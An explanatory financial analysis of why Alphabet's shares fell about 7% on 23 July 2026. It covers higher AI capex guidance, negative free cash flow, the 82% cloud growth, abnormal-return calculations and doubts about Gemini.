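# Why Alphabet's shares fell in July 2026 after it raised AI spending and reported 82% cloud growth

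## What did Alphabet report on 22 July 2026?

Alphabet Inc. is the American holding company that owns Google. On Wednesday 22 July 2026, after the US stock market closed, it published its second-quarter results, covering April to June. Revenue grew 24% from a year earlier. Revenue at Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and sells software to other organisations, grew 82%. Alphabet also raised its planned spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, mostly for data centres and the machines inside them. Its shares fell 7.1% the next day.

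### How Alphabet earns its money, and why AI needs data centres

Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising. A shop pays to appear beside the results when someone searches for running shoes, and Alphabet usually earns its fee when the person clicks the ad. In its earnings release, Alphabet (2026) reported $63.3 billion in revenue from "Google Search & other" for the quarter, a little over half of the total. YouTube ads brought in $11.1 billion, and ads on other companies' sites and apps brought in $7.3 billion. Subscriptions such as YouTube Premium, together with the app store and devices such as the Pixel phone, added $12.9 billion. Alphabet groups all of this as Google Services.

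Google Cloud, a separate segment, brought in about a fifth of Alphabet's revenue but accounted for $11.1 billion of the $23.4 billion increase in revenue over the year. Most of the profit still came from Google Services, the segment that includes advertising. Its operating income (revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and investment gains) was $39.5 billion, against $8.8 billion at Cloud. Cloud's operating income had been $2.8 billion a year earlier.

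Both segments rely on the same expensive equipment for AI. A model such as Google's Gemini is a vast set of numbers. To train it, engineers run enormous quantities of text and images through the model and gradually adjust those numbers, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Each answer to a user then takes more computing. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alphabet's chief executive said in his published remarks that Google's model interfaces were handling about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

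Specialised chips do this work, either Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). They need fast links to one another and a lot of electricity and cooling, so companies house thousands of them together in data centres. Pichai described a Google network that can connect a million such chips across several sites.

Cloud customers share this capacity with the rest of Alphabet. On the call with analysts after the release, Pichai said that developing the most advanced models comes first, and that Cloud and core products such as Search and YouTube use what remains (Alphabet, 2026). Demand from all of these exceeded what Alphabet could supply. The planned spending therefore supports more than the cloud business, and cloud revenue captures only part of the return Alphabet hoped to get from it.

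### The quarter in figures

| Measure | April–June 2026 | April–June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $119.8 billion | $96.4 billion | up 24% |
| Google Cloud revenue | $24.8 billion | $13.6 billion | up 82% |
| Operating income | $40.8 billion | $31.3 billion | up 30% |
| Net income | $112.1 billion | $28.2 billion | up 298% |
| Operating cash flow | $39.1 billion | $27.7 billion | up 41% |
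| Capital expenditure | $44.9 billion | $22.4 billion | up 100% |
| Free cash flow | −$5.9 billion | $5.3 billion | down $11.2 billion |
| Google Cloud backlog, end of June | $514 billion | – | up more than $50 billion in three months |

Cloud's growth had already been speeding up, from 48% to 63% over the two previous quarters (Quartz, 2026). The jump to 82% may partly reflect a new source of revenue, since Alphabet began booking sales of complete TPU systems this quarter.

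Some of the figures in circulation are wrong, so Alphabet's own documents are a safer source. A summary on the trading platform Webull, *Alphabet Inc. Reports Quarterly Results for the Period Ended June 30, 2026*, gives revenue as $69.1 billion and capital expenditure as $7.4 billion, both far off. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud revenue growth in Q2 up 82%* gives net income as $112 million, which is off by a factor of a thousand. In Alphabet's release, $22.4 billion is both capital expenditure a year earlier and the currency-adjusted rise in total revenue, so citing it as cloud revenue would also be a mistake.

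### Why the record profit says little about the business

Net income, the profit left after all costs, taxes and investment gains or losses, was $112.1 billion, nearly three times operating income. The difference came from $98.0 billion of "other income", not from selling advertisements and cloud services. Other income included a $99.0 billion gain on shares that Alphabet owns in other companies, partly offset by interest and other costs.

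Almost all of the gain was unrealised, meaning that the shares had risen in value but Alphabet had not sold them. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, Alphabet attributed the gains mainly to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and to "a private company" that it did not name. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*, identified the other main source as Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. SpaceX had listed on the stock market in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, up from $400 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's valuation had risen from $350 billion to $965 billion.

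Alphabet values listed shares at their market price at the end of each quarter, but it carries most private holdings at what it paid and changes that figure when somebody buys or sells similar shares in the same company at a different price. One funding round can therefore add tens of billions of dollars to a quarter's profit. Alphabet booked $77.4 billion of unrealised gains on private holdings and $21.4 billion on listed and other shares. This suggests that Anthropic accounted for the larger part of the gains, although SpaceX was also private for most of the quarter and Alphabet published no split by company.

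Alphabet calculated that, after tax, the gains added $77.1 billion to net income and accounted for $6.26 of the $9.11 in earnings per share. Without them, net income would have been about $35.0 billion, or $2.85 a share. That is 24% more than the $28.2 billion of a year earlier, when gains on shares were small, so profit from the business itself grew about as fast as revenue.

Alphabet also could not quickly use the paper gains to pay for data centres. Its SpaceX shares were worth $94.1 billion at the end of June, but all were subject to selling restrictions, some of which run into the third quarter of 2027.

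### Capital expenditure, depreciation and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. For Alphabet these are mostly servers, networking equipment, and land and buildings for data centres. About 60% of the second-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking.

A company deducts capex from profit over the assumed useful life of the asset it buys, rather than when it spends the money. This yearly charge is called depreciation. If a company buys $1 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, it charges $200 million a year. Alphabet starts depreciating an asset only once it is ready for use, and notes that the wait can last from months to years, since a data centre takes several years to build.

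Alphabet spent $44.9 billion on capex in the quarter but charged only $7.1 billion of depreciation on its property and equipment. Most of the cost of the building programme had yet to reduce operating income, which was $40.8 billion. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts to expect higher depreciation and higher running costs, such as energy.

Cash accounts show the spending straight away. Operating cash flow is the cash that the business produces before capex. To calculate it, Alphabet starts from net income and takes out whatever brought in no cash, so the $99.0 billion of investment gains disappears at this step. After the other adjustments $39.1 billion remained. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex:

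$39.069 billion − $44.924 billion = −$5.855 billion

In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations produced less cash than the company spent on equipment and buildings. Operating cash flow was well above its level a year earlier, but capital expenditure (capex) had doubled. Operating cash flow minus capex had been $24.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $24.6 billion in the fourth and $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

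Alphabet's free cash flow was still positive over the twelve months to June, at $53.3 billion. The company held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities, including $87.1 billion in shares of listed companies, and had raised $49.6 billion in June by selling new stock. Ashkenazi warned, however, that free cash flow would remain under pressure.

### The cloud backlog

Google Cloud's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet counted as earned, was $514 billion at the end of June. That is more than five years of cloud revenue at the second quarter's pace. The backlog excludes cancellable contracts.

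Alphabet expected to recognise just over half of the backlog as revenue within 24 months. Spread evenly, that comes to roughly $32 billion a quarter from existing contracts, compared with the $24.8 billion Cloud had just reported. The timing is uncertain because it depends on when customers use the services and whether Alphabet has enough data centres to deliver them. The large backlog is evidence of demand, but it also obliges Alphabet to build more capacity. The total includes TPU systems that Alphabet has agreed to sell, though Ashkenazi said ordinary cloud contracts made up the vast majority.

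### Three spending ranges in six months

Guidance is a company's own published forecast. Alphabet gives a range for each year's capex, and by July it had given three for 2026.

In February, the range was $175–185 billion, about twice the $91.4 billion that Alphabet spent in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Ashkenazi said then that most of the money would go on computing capacity for Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, and on meeting demand from cloud customers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Alphabet raised the range to $180–190 billion in April, with its first-quarter results, and to $195–205 billion in July.

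The midpoint of the spending range rose by $5 billion in April and by $15 billion in July. Alphabet had spent $80.6 billion in the first half of the year, so the new range implied another $114 billion to $124 billion in the second half, or $57–62 billion a quarter. Quarterly spending of $44.9 billion had already pushed free cash flow below zero.

Ashkenazi said the July increase was "primarily due to an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand". Data centres and equipment were arriving sooner than Alphabet had planned, so more of the cost fell in 2026. Earlier delivery alone would be fairly reassuring, because it would not raise total spending and Alphabet could start earning from the equipment sooner. But Ashkenazi also repeated that capex would "increase significantly" in 2027 and put off giving a figure, so investors could not tell how much of the extra $15 billion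 was spending brought forward and how much was additional. Even with the faster deliveries, Alphabet was short of capacity and planned to rent some from other companies in the third quarter, which would modestly reduce Cloud's profit margin.

Investors had expectations for most of these figures before 22 July, usually measured by consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts. The surprise is the difference between the actual figure and consensus. S&P Global (2026) calculated that cloud revenue was 10.0% above consensus. This implies that analysts had expected about $22.5 billion, already about 65% more than a year earlier, and that the surprise was about $2.3 billion.

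## How far did the shares fall, and how much of the fall was specific to Alphabet?

Alphabet published its results on the afternoon of 22 July, and its shares fell during the conference call that followed. The Reuters report *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven quarterly beat* (Sophia and Cai, 2026) described the stock as volatile but mostly flat until Ashkenazi announced the new capex range. Investors already had the release, which showed 82% cloud growth and negative free cash flow. The new spending plan therefore looks like the trigger, although some investors may simply have needed time to read the release.

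Reports of this first fall range from 2% to 5% because journalists checked the price at different times. *US Futures Slip Ahead of More Earnings* (Ferrer, 2026) put it at nearly 5% at about 7:26 p.m. in New York. An earlier version of Reuters's *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven earnings beat* (2026) also reported nearly 5%, and the later version reported about 3%. By 8:38 p.m., SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) reported "more than 2%". The shares therefore seem to have recovered part of the loss during the evening. Few people trade at that hour and fairly small orders can move the price, so these figures are a poor guide to what investors as a whole thought.

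The recovery did not last, and on 23 July Alphabet's Class A shares (GOOGL), which carry votes, closed down 7.13% at $317.69, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 23* (2026). Investors traded 68.6 million of them, a little over twice the three-month average of 32.5 million. The Class C shares (GOOG), which carry no votes, fell 6.89% to $318.34, according to Briefing.com's *Stocks slide as investors reassess AI spending outlook while oil surges* (2026). Some accounts of the day give 6.9% and others 7.1% because they quote different share classes.

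Alphabet's market value fell from $4.183 trillion to $3.889 trillion in one day. Benzinga's *Alphabet Lost $294 Billion in One Brutal Day* called it the company's worst trading day since May 2025 and its largest one-day dollar loss yet. The dollar loss was a record mostly because Alphabet had become so big. The shares had traded as low as $177.54 within the previous year, and the same percentage fall from that price would have erased about half as much value.

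Option prices before the earnings report implied that some traders expected a large swing in Alphabet's shares, in either direction. Early in the session, when the shares were down 5.3%, Kinahan (2026) wrote in *Markets Track Lower as AI Spending Soars* that the fall was in line with the move implied by option prices. The shares had fallen much further by the close.

The $294 billion loss in market value was almost twenty times the $15 billion that Alphabet had added to the midpoint of its 2026 spending plan, so one year's extra spending cannot explain the whole fall. Investors must also have changed their minds about later years or about the risk, or reacted to news that wasn't about Alphabet, of which there was plenty that day.

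### The rest of the market on 23 July

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.21%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted more towards technology, fell 2.15%, according to CommBank's *Wall Street Investors digest tech earnings* (2026). Tesla fell 14.55% after it reported disappointing profits and bigger spending plans. All of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) closed lower.

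An index of those seven companies dropped 4.8% in its worst day since April 2025, Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*. The combined loss was $797 billion according to a Bloomberg headline linked in their article, and $787 billion according to Revell (2026) in *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears*. Alphabet accounted for a little over a third of the loss on either count.

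Most other companies' shares did much better. The ordinary S&P 500 weights companies by market value, so a few very large companies dominate it. The equal-weight version, which counts every company equally, fell only 0.4%. Industrial shares rose 1.8%, helped by good results from several companies, and health care shares rose 1.3%.

Meanwhile, oil surged after the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, attacked two Saudi tankers in the Red Sea. Fighting between the United States and Iran had already nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz. Brent crude, the international benchmark, settled 7% higher at $100.69 a barrel, its highest since 22 May, according to S&P Global's *Oil tops $100/b after Houthis attack two Saudi tankers in Red Sea* (2026).

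Expensive oil raises inflation, which gives the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, a reason to raise interest rates. An unusually strong jobs figure that morning gave it another reason. Briefing.com's *Futures point to sharply lower open* (2026) put new claims for unemployment benefit at 187,000, the fewest since September 1969. The 10-year Treasury yield, the rate at which the US government borrows for ten years, rose 0.05 percentage points to 4.70%. Market prices implied a 35.8% chance of a rate rise the following week, up from 11.8% a week earlier.

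Higher interest rates reduce what profits several years away are worth today, and the share prices of fast-growing companies depend heavily on such profits. Alphabet's shares would probably have fallen somewhat on 23 July even if the company had reported nothing the night before.

Companies that stood to receive Alphabet's money did much better. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out data centres full of AI chips, rose 4% and 5% in late trading on 22 July after Ashkenazi said Alphabet would rent more capacity from others. The main index of American chip shares slipped only 0.5% the next day, in a month when chip shares fell heavily. In Tokyo, chipmakers helped lift the Nikkei index, and a local analyst quoted in Barchart's *Stocks Slip Before the Open as Alphabet Revives AI Spending Worries* (2026) credited Alphabet's investment plans.

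Investors seem to have believed that Alphabet would spend the money but doubted that its shareholders would get enough back. If they had lost faith in AI altogether that day, the suppliers' shares should have fallen about as much as their customers' shares.

### Subtracting the market's move

Analysts who want to separate a company's own news from the general mood calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's move that the market's move does not explain:

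abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

Beta measures how strongly a share usually responds to the market. A beta of 1.23 means that when the market has moved by 1%, the share has on average moved by 1.23% in the same direction. That is the figure for Alphabet in MarketBeat's *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Up 1.3%*, from June 2026, and on Google's own finance page in early July. With the Class A shares and the S&P 500, the sum is:

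−7.13% − (1.23 × −1.21%) = −5.64%

On this calculation, the market explains about 1.5 percentage points of the fall. Alphabet's own news explains about 5.6 points, which is nearly four fifths of the total, or roughly $230 billion of the $294 billion.

Beta depends on the period used to estimate it. In May, Locos de Wall Street, a Spanish-language investing platform, listed Alphabet's beta as 1.56 over one year, 1.16 over three years and 1.27 over five. The choice of market index also matters, so the table shows the abnormal return for several betas, first against the ordinary S&P 500 and then against the equal-weight version.

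| Beta | S&P 500 (down 1.21%) | Equal-weight S&P 500 (down 0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −5.9% | −6.7% |
| 1.16 | −5.7% | −6.7% |
| 1.23 | −5.6% | −6.6% |
| 1.56 | −5.2% | −6.5% |

The second column of results is rougher than the first because data providers normally estimate beta against an ordinary index, not an equal-weight one. Still, the choice of index changes the answer more than any plausible choice of beta does. In every version, Alphabet's own news accounts for at least 5 of the 7 points of the fall.

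FN2's *Alphabet Q2 2026*, a page from a financial data service, gives an abnormal return of −5.7%, which is in the same range. It subtracts the 1.21% fall in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 from the 6.89% fall in the Class C shares, which assumes a beta of 1. The close match with the −5.64% above is partly luck. FN2's lower beta makes the abnormal fall larger, while its use of the share class that fell less makes it smaller, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

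### Why the split is uncertain

The formula does not account for Alphabet's own effect on the market. US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026) puts the two share classes together at about 7.2% of the S&P 500 on 7 May, when the share price was about $400. At July's lower price the weight was probably nearer 6%, and a 7% fall in a company of that weight takes about 0.4 percentage points off the index. Alphabet therefore accounted for roughly a third of the S&P 500's fall that day.

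Alphabet is part of the S&P 500, so subtracting the index's return also subtracts some of Alphabet's own fall. Without Alphabet, the index would have fallen about 0.8%, which gives Alphabet an abnormal return of about −6.1% at a beta of 1.23. The Nasdaq Composite is a worse benchmark because the largest technology companies have more weight in it. Even the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks only 30 companies, had included Alphabet since 29 June, as S&P Dow Jones Indices announced in *Alphabet Set to Join and Honeywell International to Remain in Dow Jones* (2026).

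Alphabet's report also hurt other companies' shares. Amazon fell 4.57%, Meta 3.36% and Microsoft 2.24%, though none of the three had yet published its results. Briefing.com suggested in its closing report that Alphabet's higher budget would leave its rivals little choice but to keep raising theirs. If that is right, part of the "market" decline in the formula resulted from Alphabet's announcement, and −5.6% understates the damage.

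The falls in Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could instead reflect pressures that would hit Alphabet too, such as higher interest rates or a general worry about AI budgets, because the three resemble Alphabet more than the average company does. Their shares fell 3.4% on average, so Alphabet's fell only about 3.7 points more. That gap is a reasonable measure of how much worse investors judged Alphabet than its rivals. It underestimates how far the report pushed down Alphabet's shares, because it assumes that the rivals would have fallen just as far without the report.

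The effects of oil and interest rates are harder to separate out. O'Hare (2026), in *Bull market foundation feeling the shakes*, blamed the day's losses on Alphabet's spending plans, the jump in oil and the rise in bond yields, without estimating how much each contributed. Beta averages a share's response to the market over many kinds of day. When the bad news is about interest rates, a company whose hoped-for returns are mostly years away may fall by more than its beta predicts, and the formula then counts the extra fall as specific to the company.

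An abnormal return also includes the effect of any other news about the company. Ringside's *Post-Bell · Jul 23* (2026), a market newsletter, reported that the European Commission had fined Google about $1 billion that day in an antitrust case. The fine is tiny compared with the shares' $294 billion loss, and that day's other market reports focused on the spending plan.

### What the order of events adds

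The timing also helps separate the causes. Alphabet's shares were already down on the evening of 22 July, soon after Ashkenazi gave the new range, while futures on the main indexes had only slipped. These contracts trade overnight and show where investors expect the market to open. Oil had been rising on tension between the United States and Iran, but Newsfirst's *Houthis Claim Attack on Two Saudi Oil Tankers* (2026), an early Sri Lankan report of the Houthi claim, appeared at about 2 a.m. New York time, hours after the call.

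The next table shows both prices through 23 July and uses the same beta of 1.23. The first row uses Barchart data for the Class A shares. The other rows use Class C prices from Briefing.com, including its morning updates *Futures point to lower open* (2026) and *Stocks move lower as oil rises, mega-caps retreat* (2026). The S&P 500 figures for times before the market opened come from futures.

| Time in New York | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
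|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning | nearly −4% | −0.25% | about −3.7% |
| 8:05 a.m. | −4.6% | −0.7% | −3.7% |
| 10:05 a.m. | −6.6% | −0.9% | −5.5% |
| Close | −6.9% | −1.2% | −5.4% |

By the time of the first row, American oil was already up more than 4% and the tanker attacks were public. The wider market had barely reacted, but Alphabet was down almost 4%. That part of the fall is very hard to attribute to anything except Alphabet's report.

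It is unclear how much of the extra 2 points that Alphabet lost between 8:05 and 10:05 was specific to the company. The wider market could explain the loss, since the jobless figures came out in those two hours, oil and bond yields kept climbing, and at 9:17 futures pointed to the S&P 500 opening about 1.3% lower. But regular trading also began at 9:30, and many large investors wait for it because they can sell large amounts with less effect on the price. Their view of Alphabet's plan would have reached the share price only then. This seems the likelier explanation for most of the 2 points, because the S&P 500 was only slightly lower at 10:05 than futures had indicated two hours before, though prices alone are not enough to confirm it.

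Company-specific selling took between 3.7% and 6.7% off Alphabet's shares, most likely between 5.5% and 6%, and was over within about half an hour of the opening. After 10:05 the shares fell roughly in step with the market.

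## What in the report was worse than investors expected?

A share price already reflects what investors expect, so it moves when a result or forecast differs from that. If everyone expects a company to spend $100 billion and it does, the price should barely change. The 5.5% to 6% fall caused by Alphabet's own news should therefore come from things that investors had not foreseen, or had expected to be milder.

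Capex doubled in the second quarter to $44.9 billion, but this was close to analysts' average forecast, which was $44.15 billion according to Outlook Business' *Google Parent Alphabet Doubles Down on AI* and $44.8 billion according to SiliconANGLE. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) put the spending slightly below the consensus in Visible Alpha, S&P Global's database of analysts' forecasts. The averages differ because each provider collects forecasts from a different group of analysts. Alphabet's plans for future spending, however, were higher than investors expected.

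### Spending forecasts for 2026 and 2027

The midpoint of Alphabet's new spending range for 2026 is $200 billion, which is $12–13 billion more than analysts expected before the report. Their consensus was $187.8 billion according to Visible Alpha and $187.1 billion according to FactSet, whose figure appears in Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet*. Both averages were in the upper half of the old range of $180–190 billion, so analysts had probably expected Alphabet to raise it a little. But even the bottom of the new range was more than $7 billion above consensus.

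All of the unexpected spending was planned for the second half of the year. Alphabet had spent $80.6 billion by the end of June, so the consensus implied about $107 billion for the remaining six months. The midpoint of the company's new forecast implies $119.4 billion, 11–12% more.

Ashkenazi's warning of a significant increase in 2027 repeated one she had given in April (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and analysts had already built a large increase into their forecasts. On the day of the results, *Alphabet earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gave a 2027 consensus of $263.3 billion, 40% more than the consensus for 2026. But the same 40% growth from a higher starting point of $200 billion would take capex to about $280 billion in 2027, some $17 billion above the consensus.

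At least one analyst expected far more than that. Guggenheim Securities, an investment bank, forecast nearly $350 billion of capex for 2027, against a Wall Street average of $265 billion, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet AI Bill Steals Spotlight From Blockbuster Q2 Earnings*. Capex would have to grow by 75% in a year to reach Guggenheim's figure. Although this is only one bank's forecast, it indicates how high a pessimistic investor might have thought spending could go.

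On the call, Alphabet (2026) set no upper limit on capital spending. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked how the company was constraining its 2027 budget, and Ashkenazi replied that it would keep investing as long as it saw attractive returns. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson took the comments to mean "higher spend for longer".

Alphabet's quarterly filing, published on 23 July, gave investors more evidence of long-term spending. The company's contracted future purchases had reached $811 billion, nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure*. About $200.7 billion of the total was short-term. The increase alone exceeded the capex analysts had expected from Alphabet in 2026 and 2027 combined. *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it's never done* (Roytburg, 2026) also highlights about $51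 billion for backstopping other companies' data centres, which normally means promising to cover payments if the other company cannot.

Adding the $811 billion to the capex forecasts would count some spending twice. PYMNTS's *Google Pushes Future Spending Commitments to $811 Billion* explains that the commitments include chips and data centres, which will appear in capex when Alphabet buys them, as well as electricity, inventory and content licences. The filing came too late to cause the fall on the evening of 22 July, but it may have added to the selling on the 23rd because it made high spending beyond 2027 look much more likely.

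### How much of the loss can the extra spending explain?

Suppose that Alphabet spends $12.9 billion more than expected in 2026, that Guggenheim is right about 2027, and that every extra dollar buys nothing of value:

($200 billion − $187.1 billion) + ($350 billion − $265 billion) = $97.9 billion

That is a third of the $294 billion Alphabet lost in market value. The table compares this extreme case with two milder ones. The last column uses only the roughly $230 billion of the loss that the wider market's fall does not explain.

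| Spending above consensus, all of it wasted | Amount | Share of the $294 billion | Share of the $230 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 only | $13 billion | 4% | 6% |
| 2026, then growth of 40% in 2027 | $30 billion | 10% | 13% |
| 2026, then Guggenheim's forecast for 2027 | $98 billion | 33% | 43% |

All three rows overstate the damage. A data centre that earns back half its cost wastes only half the money, and depreciation reduces a company's tax bill. Some of the 2026 increase is spending brought forward from later years.

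Investors must therefore have changed their minds about something bigger than the extra spending, possibly the spending already in the forecasts. Analysts had expected about $451 billion of capex over 2026 and 2027. If investors decided that each of those dollars would create 29 cents less value than they had thought, that would account for the $132 billion of company-specific loss that remains after the worst case in the table. They had some reason to doubt this spending. Jander (2026), in *Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells*, pointed to a Bloomberg report from 1 July that Meta was setting up a business to sell AI computing. Meta had planned to buy millions of Nvidia's chips, and Jander asked what this meant for AI demand if Meta now had computing power to spare.

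Investors may also have decided that Alphabet was a riskier company. Share prices are very sensitive to this. A standard formula, the Gordon growth model, gives the value of a company whose payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate for ever:

value = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is what investors want to earn each year in exchange for the risk. Suppose it is 4 percentage points higher than the growth rate. If investors demanded just 0.24 points more each year, or expected growth to be slower by the same amount, the value of the shares would fall by 5.6%, which equals the entire company-specific fall. Before the report, the shares traded at 24 times the earnings that analysts expected for 2027, according to Otto. A 5.6% fall lowers that multiple to about 22.7 if profit forecasts don't change.

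This is only an illustration, because no company grows at one steady rate. But it helps explain how a $13 billion surprise could lead to a much larger loss of $294 billion.

Some investors did describe the change in terms of risk. Jason Lemire, the chief investment officer of Bold Wealth Partners, told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that people used to think of capex as "the more the better, but now it is the less the better". He added that share sales, negative cash flow and rising debt increased the risk. Benzinga argued in its report on the $294 billion loss that investors had "heard a change in what kind of company Alphabet is", from a mature producer of cash to a builder of infrastructure. I would not rely too heavily on these remarks, because people who have to explain a fall afterwards usually find a reason, but they fit the arithmetic better than a complaint about one year's budget would.

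### Renting computing power from other companies

Ashkenazi called the plan to rent more computing power in the third quarter a "bridging strategy". If Alphabet cannot supply a customer while it builds its own data centres, the customer may sign a long contract with Microsoft or Amazon instead.

Renting capacity usually costs more than buying it, because the owner wants a profit too. Alphabet also has to deduct the rent from its profit straight away, instead of spreading the cost through depreciation. Renting therefore holds down capex but lowers the profit margin sooner.

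The largest known example is a contract with SpaceX, which investors had known about since early June. Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google can cancel if SpaceX fails to provide access to the Nvidia chips by 30 September. Verdict reported that the deal covers about 110,000 graphics processors, along with other processors and memory. That is roughly $8,400 a month for each graphics processor and its share of the rest. Google pays a reduced rate until October, so this contract probably explains only part of the warning about third-quarter margins.

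At the full rate, the SpaceX contract costs $2.8 billion a quarter, equal to about 11% of Cloud's second-quarter revenue. If Google resold all the capacity to cloud customers at cost, Cloud's revenue would rise from $24.8 billion to $27.6 billion while its operating income stayed at $8.8 billion, so its operating margin would fall from 35.6% to about 32%. The effect on profit is worse if Google uses the machines to develop Gemini, because then no customer pays for them directly. Ross Sandler of Barclays seemed to assume Google would use them that way when he brought up the SpaceX deal on the call, in a question about how Google could release models faster.

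Pichai defended the leases as a way to win large customers. He said the cost "over a few months may be very high", but the whole contract would be very profitable once Google could move the work to its own data centres. For example, if Google lost $100 million by renting capacity for a customer for six months, then earned $80 million a year for the next four and a half years, it would end up $260 million ahead.

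This argument is sensible as long as Google's own capacity arrives on time and the customer stays. But the SpaceX contract fits it badly, because Google will pay the full rate for 33 months, much longer than the six-month lease Pichai gave as an example. He may have had other leases in mind.

The warning about margins was also less surprising than it sounds. Before the report, analysts had already cut their forecast for Cloud's third-quarter margin from 35% to 31.2%, according to Otto. The second-quarter margin was 35.6%, almost 5 points above forecasts, so Cloud's margin could fall by more than 4 points in the third quarter and still match that forecast. The news about rented capacity probably hurt the shares mainly because it came with a bigger capex budget, which meant that Alphabet would spend more on its own data centres and still not have enough.

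### Earnings, margins and search

Several results for the quarter itself also fell short of forecasts, most by very little. In the table, the consensus for total revenue comes from Otto, and the other consensus figures come from SiliconANGLE.

| April–June 2026 | Consensus | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.89 | $2.85 | −1.4% |
| Search revenue | $63.4 billion | $63.3 billion | −0.2% |
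| YouTube advertising revenue | $10.81 billion | $11.06 billion | +2.3% |
| Total revenue | $117.2 billion | $119.8 billion | +2.2% |

Adjusted earnings leave out the investment gains. Otto gives a much higher consensus for earnings, $3.32 a share, which would make $2.85 a very large miss. But Kataria, who used the same database, found that operating income was broadly in line with forecasts. The gap must therefore come from items below operating income, most likely because some analysts included investment gains in their forecasts and others did not.

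The shortfall of four cents a share amounts to about $0.5 billion. If investors had concluded from it that profits would be 1.4% lower permanently, and had kept the same earnings multiple, the shares would have fallen by 1.4%. Even that very pessimistic reading of one small earnings miss would account for only a quarter of the company-specific fall.

The operating margin was 34%, and Kataria reported that analysts had expected more. Revenue was 2.2% above forecasts while operating income was about in line with them, which implies that analysts had expected a margin of nearly 35%. Cloud's operating profit beat its forecast by 26.3%, or about $1.8 billion. The rest of Alphabet must have fallen short by a similar amount, since the group's total was roughly as expected.

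Higher spending on AI is a likely reason. Research and development costs rose 32% in a year because of pay for AI specialists and higher depreciation. Alphabet also reported a $5.8 billion loss on costs it does not assign to any division, mostly for AI research that the divisions share. Investors who hoped that Cloud's growth would soon raise the group's profit had some reason to be disappointed, although Axios noted that the margin was still 1.6 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

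Search revenue grew 17% and came so close to its forecast that SiliconANGLE's description of a "poor performance" seems unfair. The outlook was a little weaker. Search growth had sped up in the third quarter of 2025, so Alphabet would now be comparing its results with a stronger period, making the same growth rate harder to reach. Ashkenazi also expected exchange rates to reduce revenue slightly in the third quarter of 2026, after they added one percentage point to growth in the second. YouTube had benefited from the football World Cup, which ended in July.

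A lasting slowdown in advertising would be serious, because Google Services earned more than four times as much operating profit as Cloud. But investors could have seen from last year's results that the comparison would get harder, and Ashkenazi didn't forecast a slump.

### Doubts about Gemini

Disappointment about Gemini is harder to measure, because nobody publishes a consensus forecast for how good an AI model will be. In May, Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship version, would come out in June. It didn't, and in mid-July Bloomberg reported that it was months behind schedule because Google wanted to improve the model's coding ability. Google had changed the training data in late June to do this but found the results disappointing, according to Android Authority's summary of the Bloomberg report.

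Coding matters commercially because companies pay a lot for models that can write and test software with little supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of Google in this market. Three of the nine analysts who spoke on the call asked about the strength of Google's models. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether Gemini could stay among the best and how Google would catch up in coding. Sandler asked about the slow pace of releases and whether the cheaper end of the market was the right place to be now that it was so crowded. Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked what advantage Google would have left if all models became equally good.

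Pichai admitted that Google needed to improve at coding. He pointed to the new Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had gained more than 10 points on a coding benchmark in six weeks, and promised new models almost every month. He replied to Nathanson that customers buy whole systems for jobs such as cybersecurity, and that the model is only one part of those systems. Sophia and Cai described his tone as unusually defensive in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*.

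The most worrying part of Pichai's answer may have been about Gemini 4, a larger model that Google had only begun to train. He said Google would need it to compete at the next frontier, and he gave no release date. An investor could reasonably conclude that 3.5 Pro would not close the gap even once it was released. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported that 3.5 Pro was still unreleased in early September.

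Earlier falls give a rough idea of how much such doubts can lower the share price. Alphabet's shares dropped nearly 3% after the Bloomberg report, according to Outlook Business. On 22 June they had fallen 6.8%, a loss of more than $256 billion, after two leading researchers left within days of each other, Rallies reported. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead the Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic.

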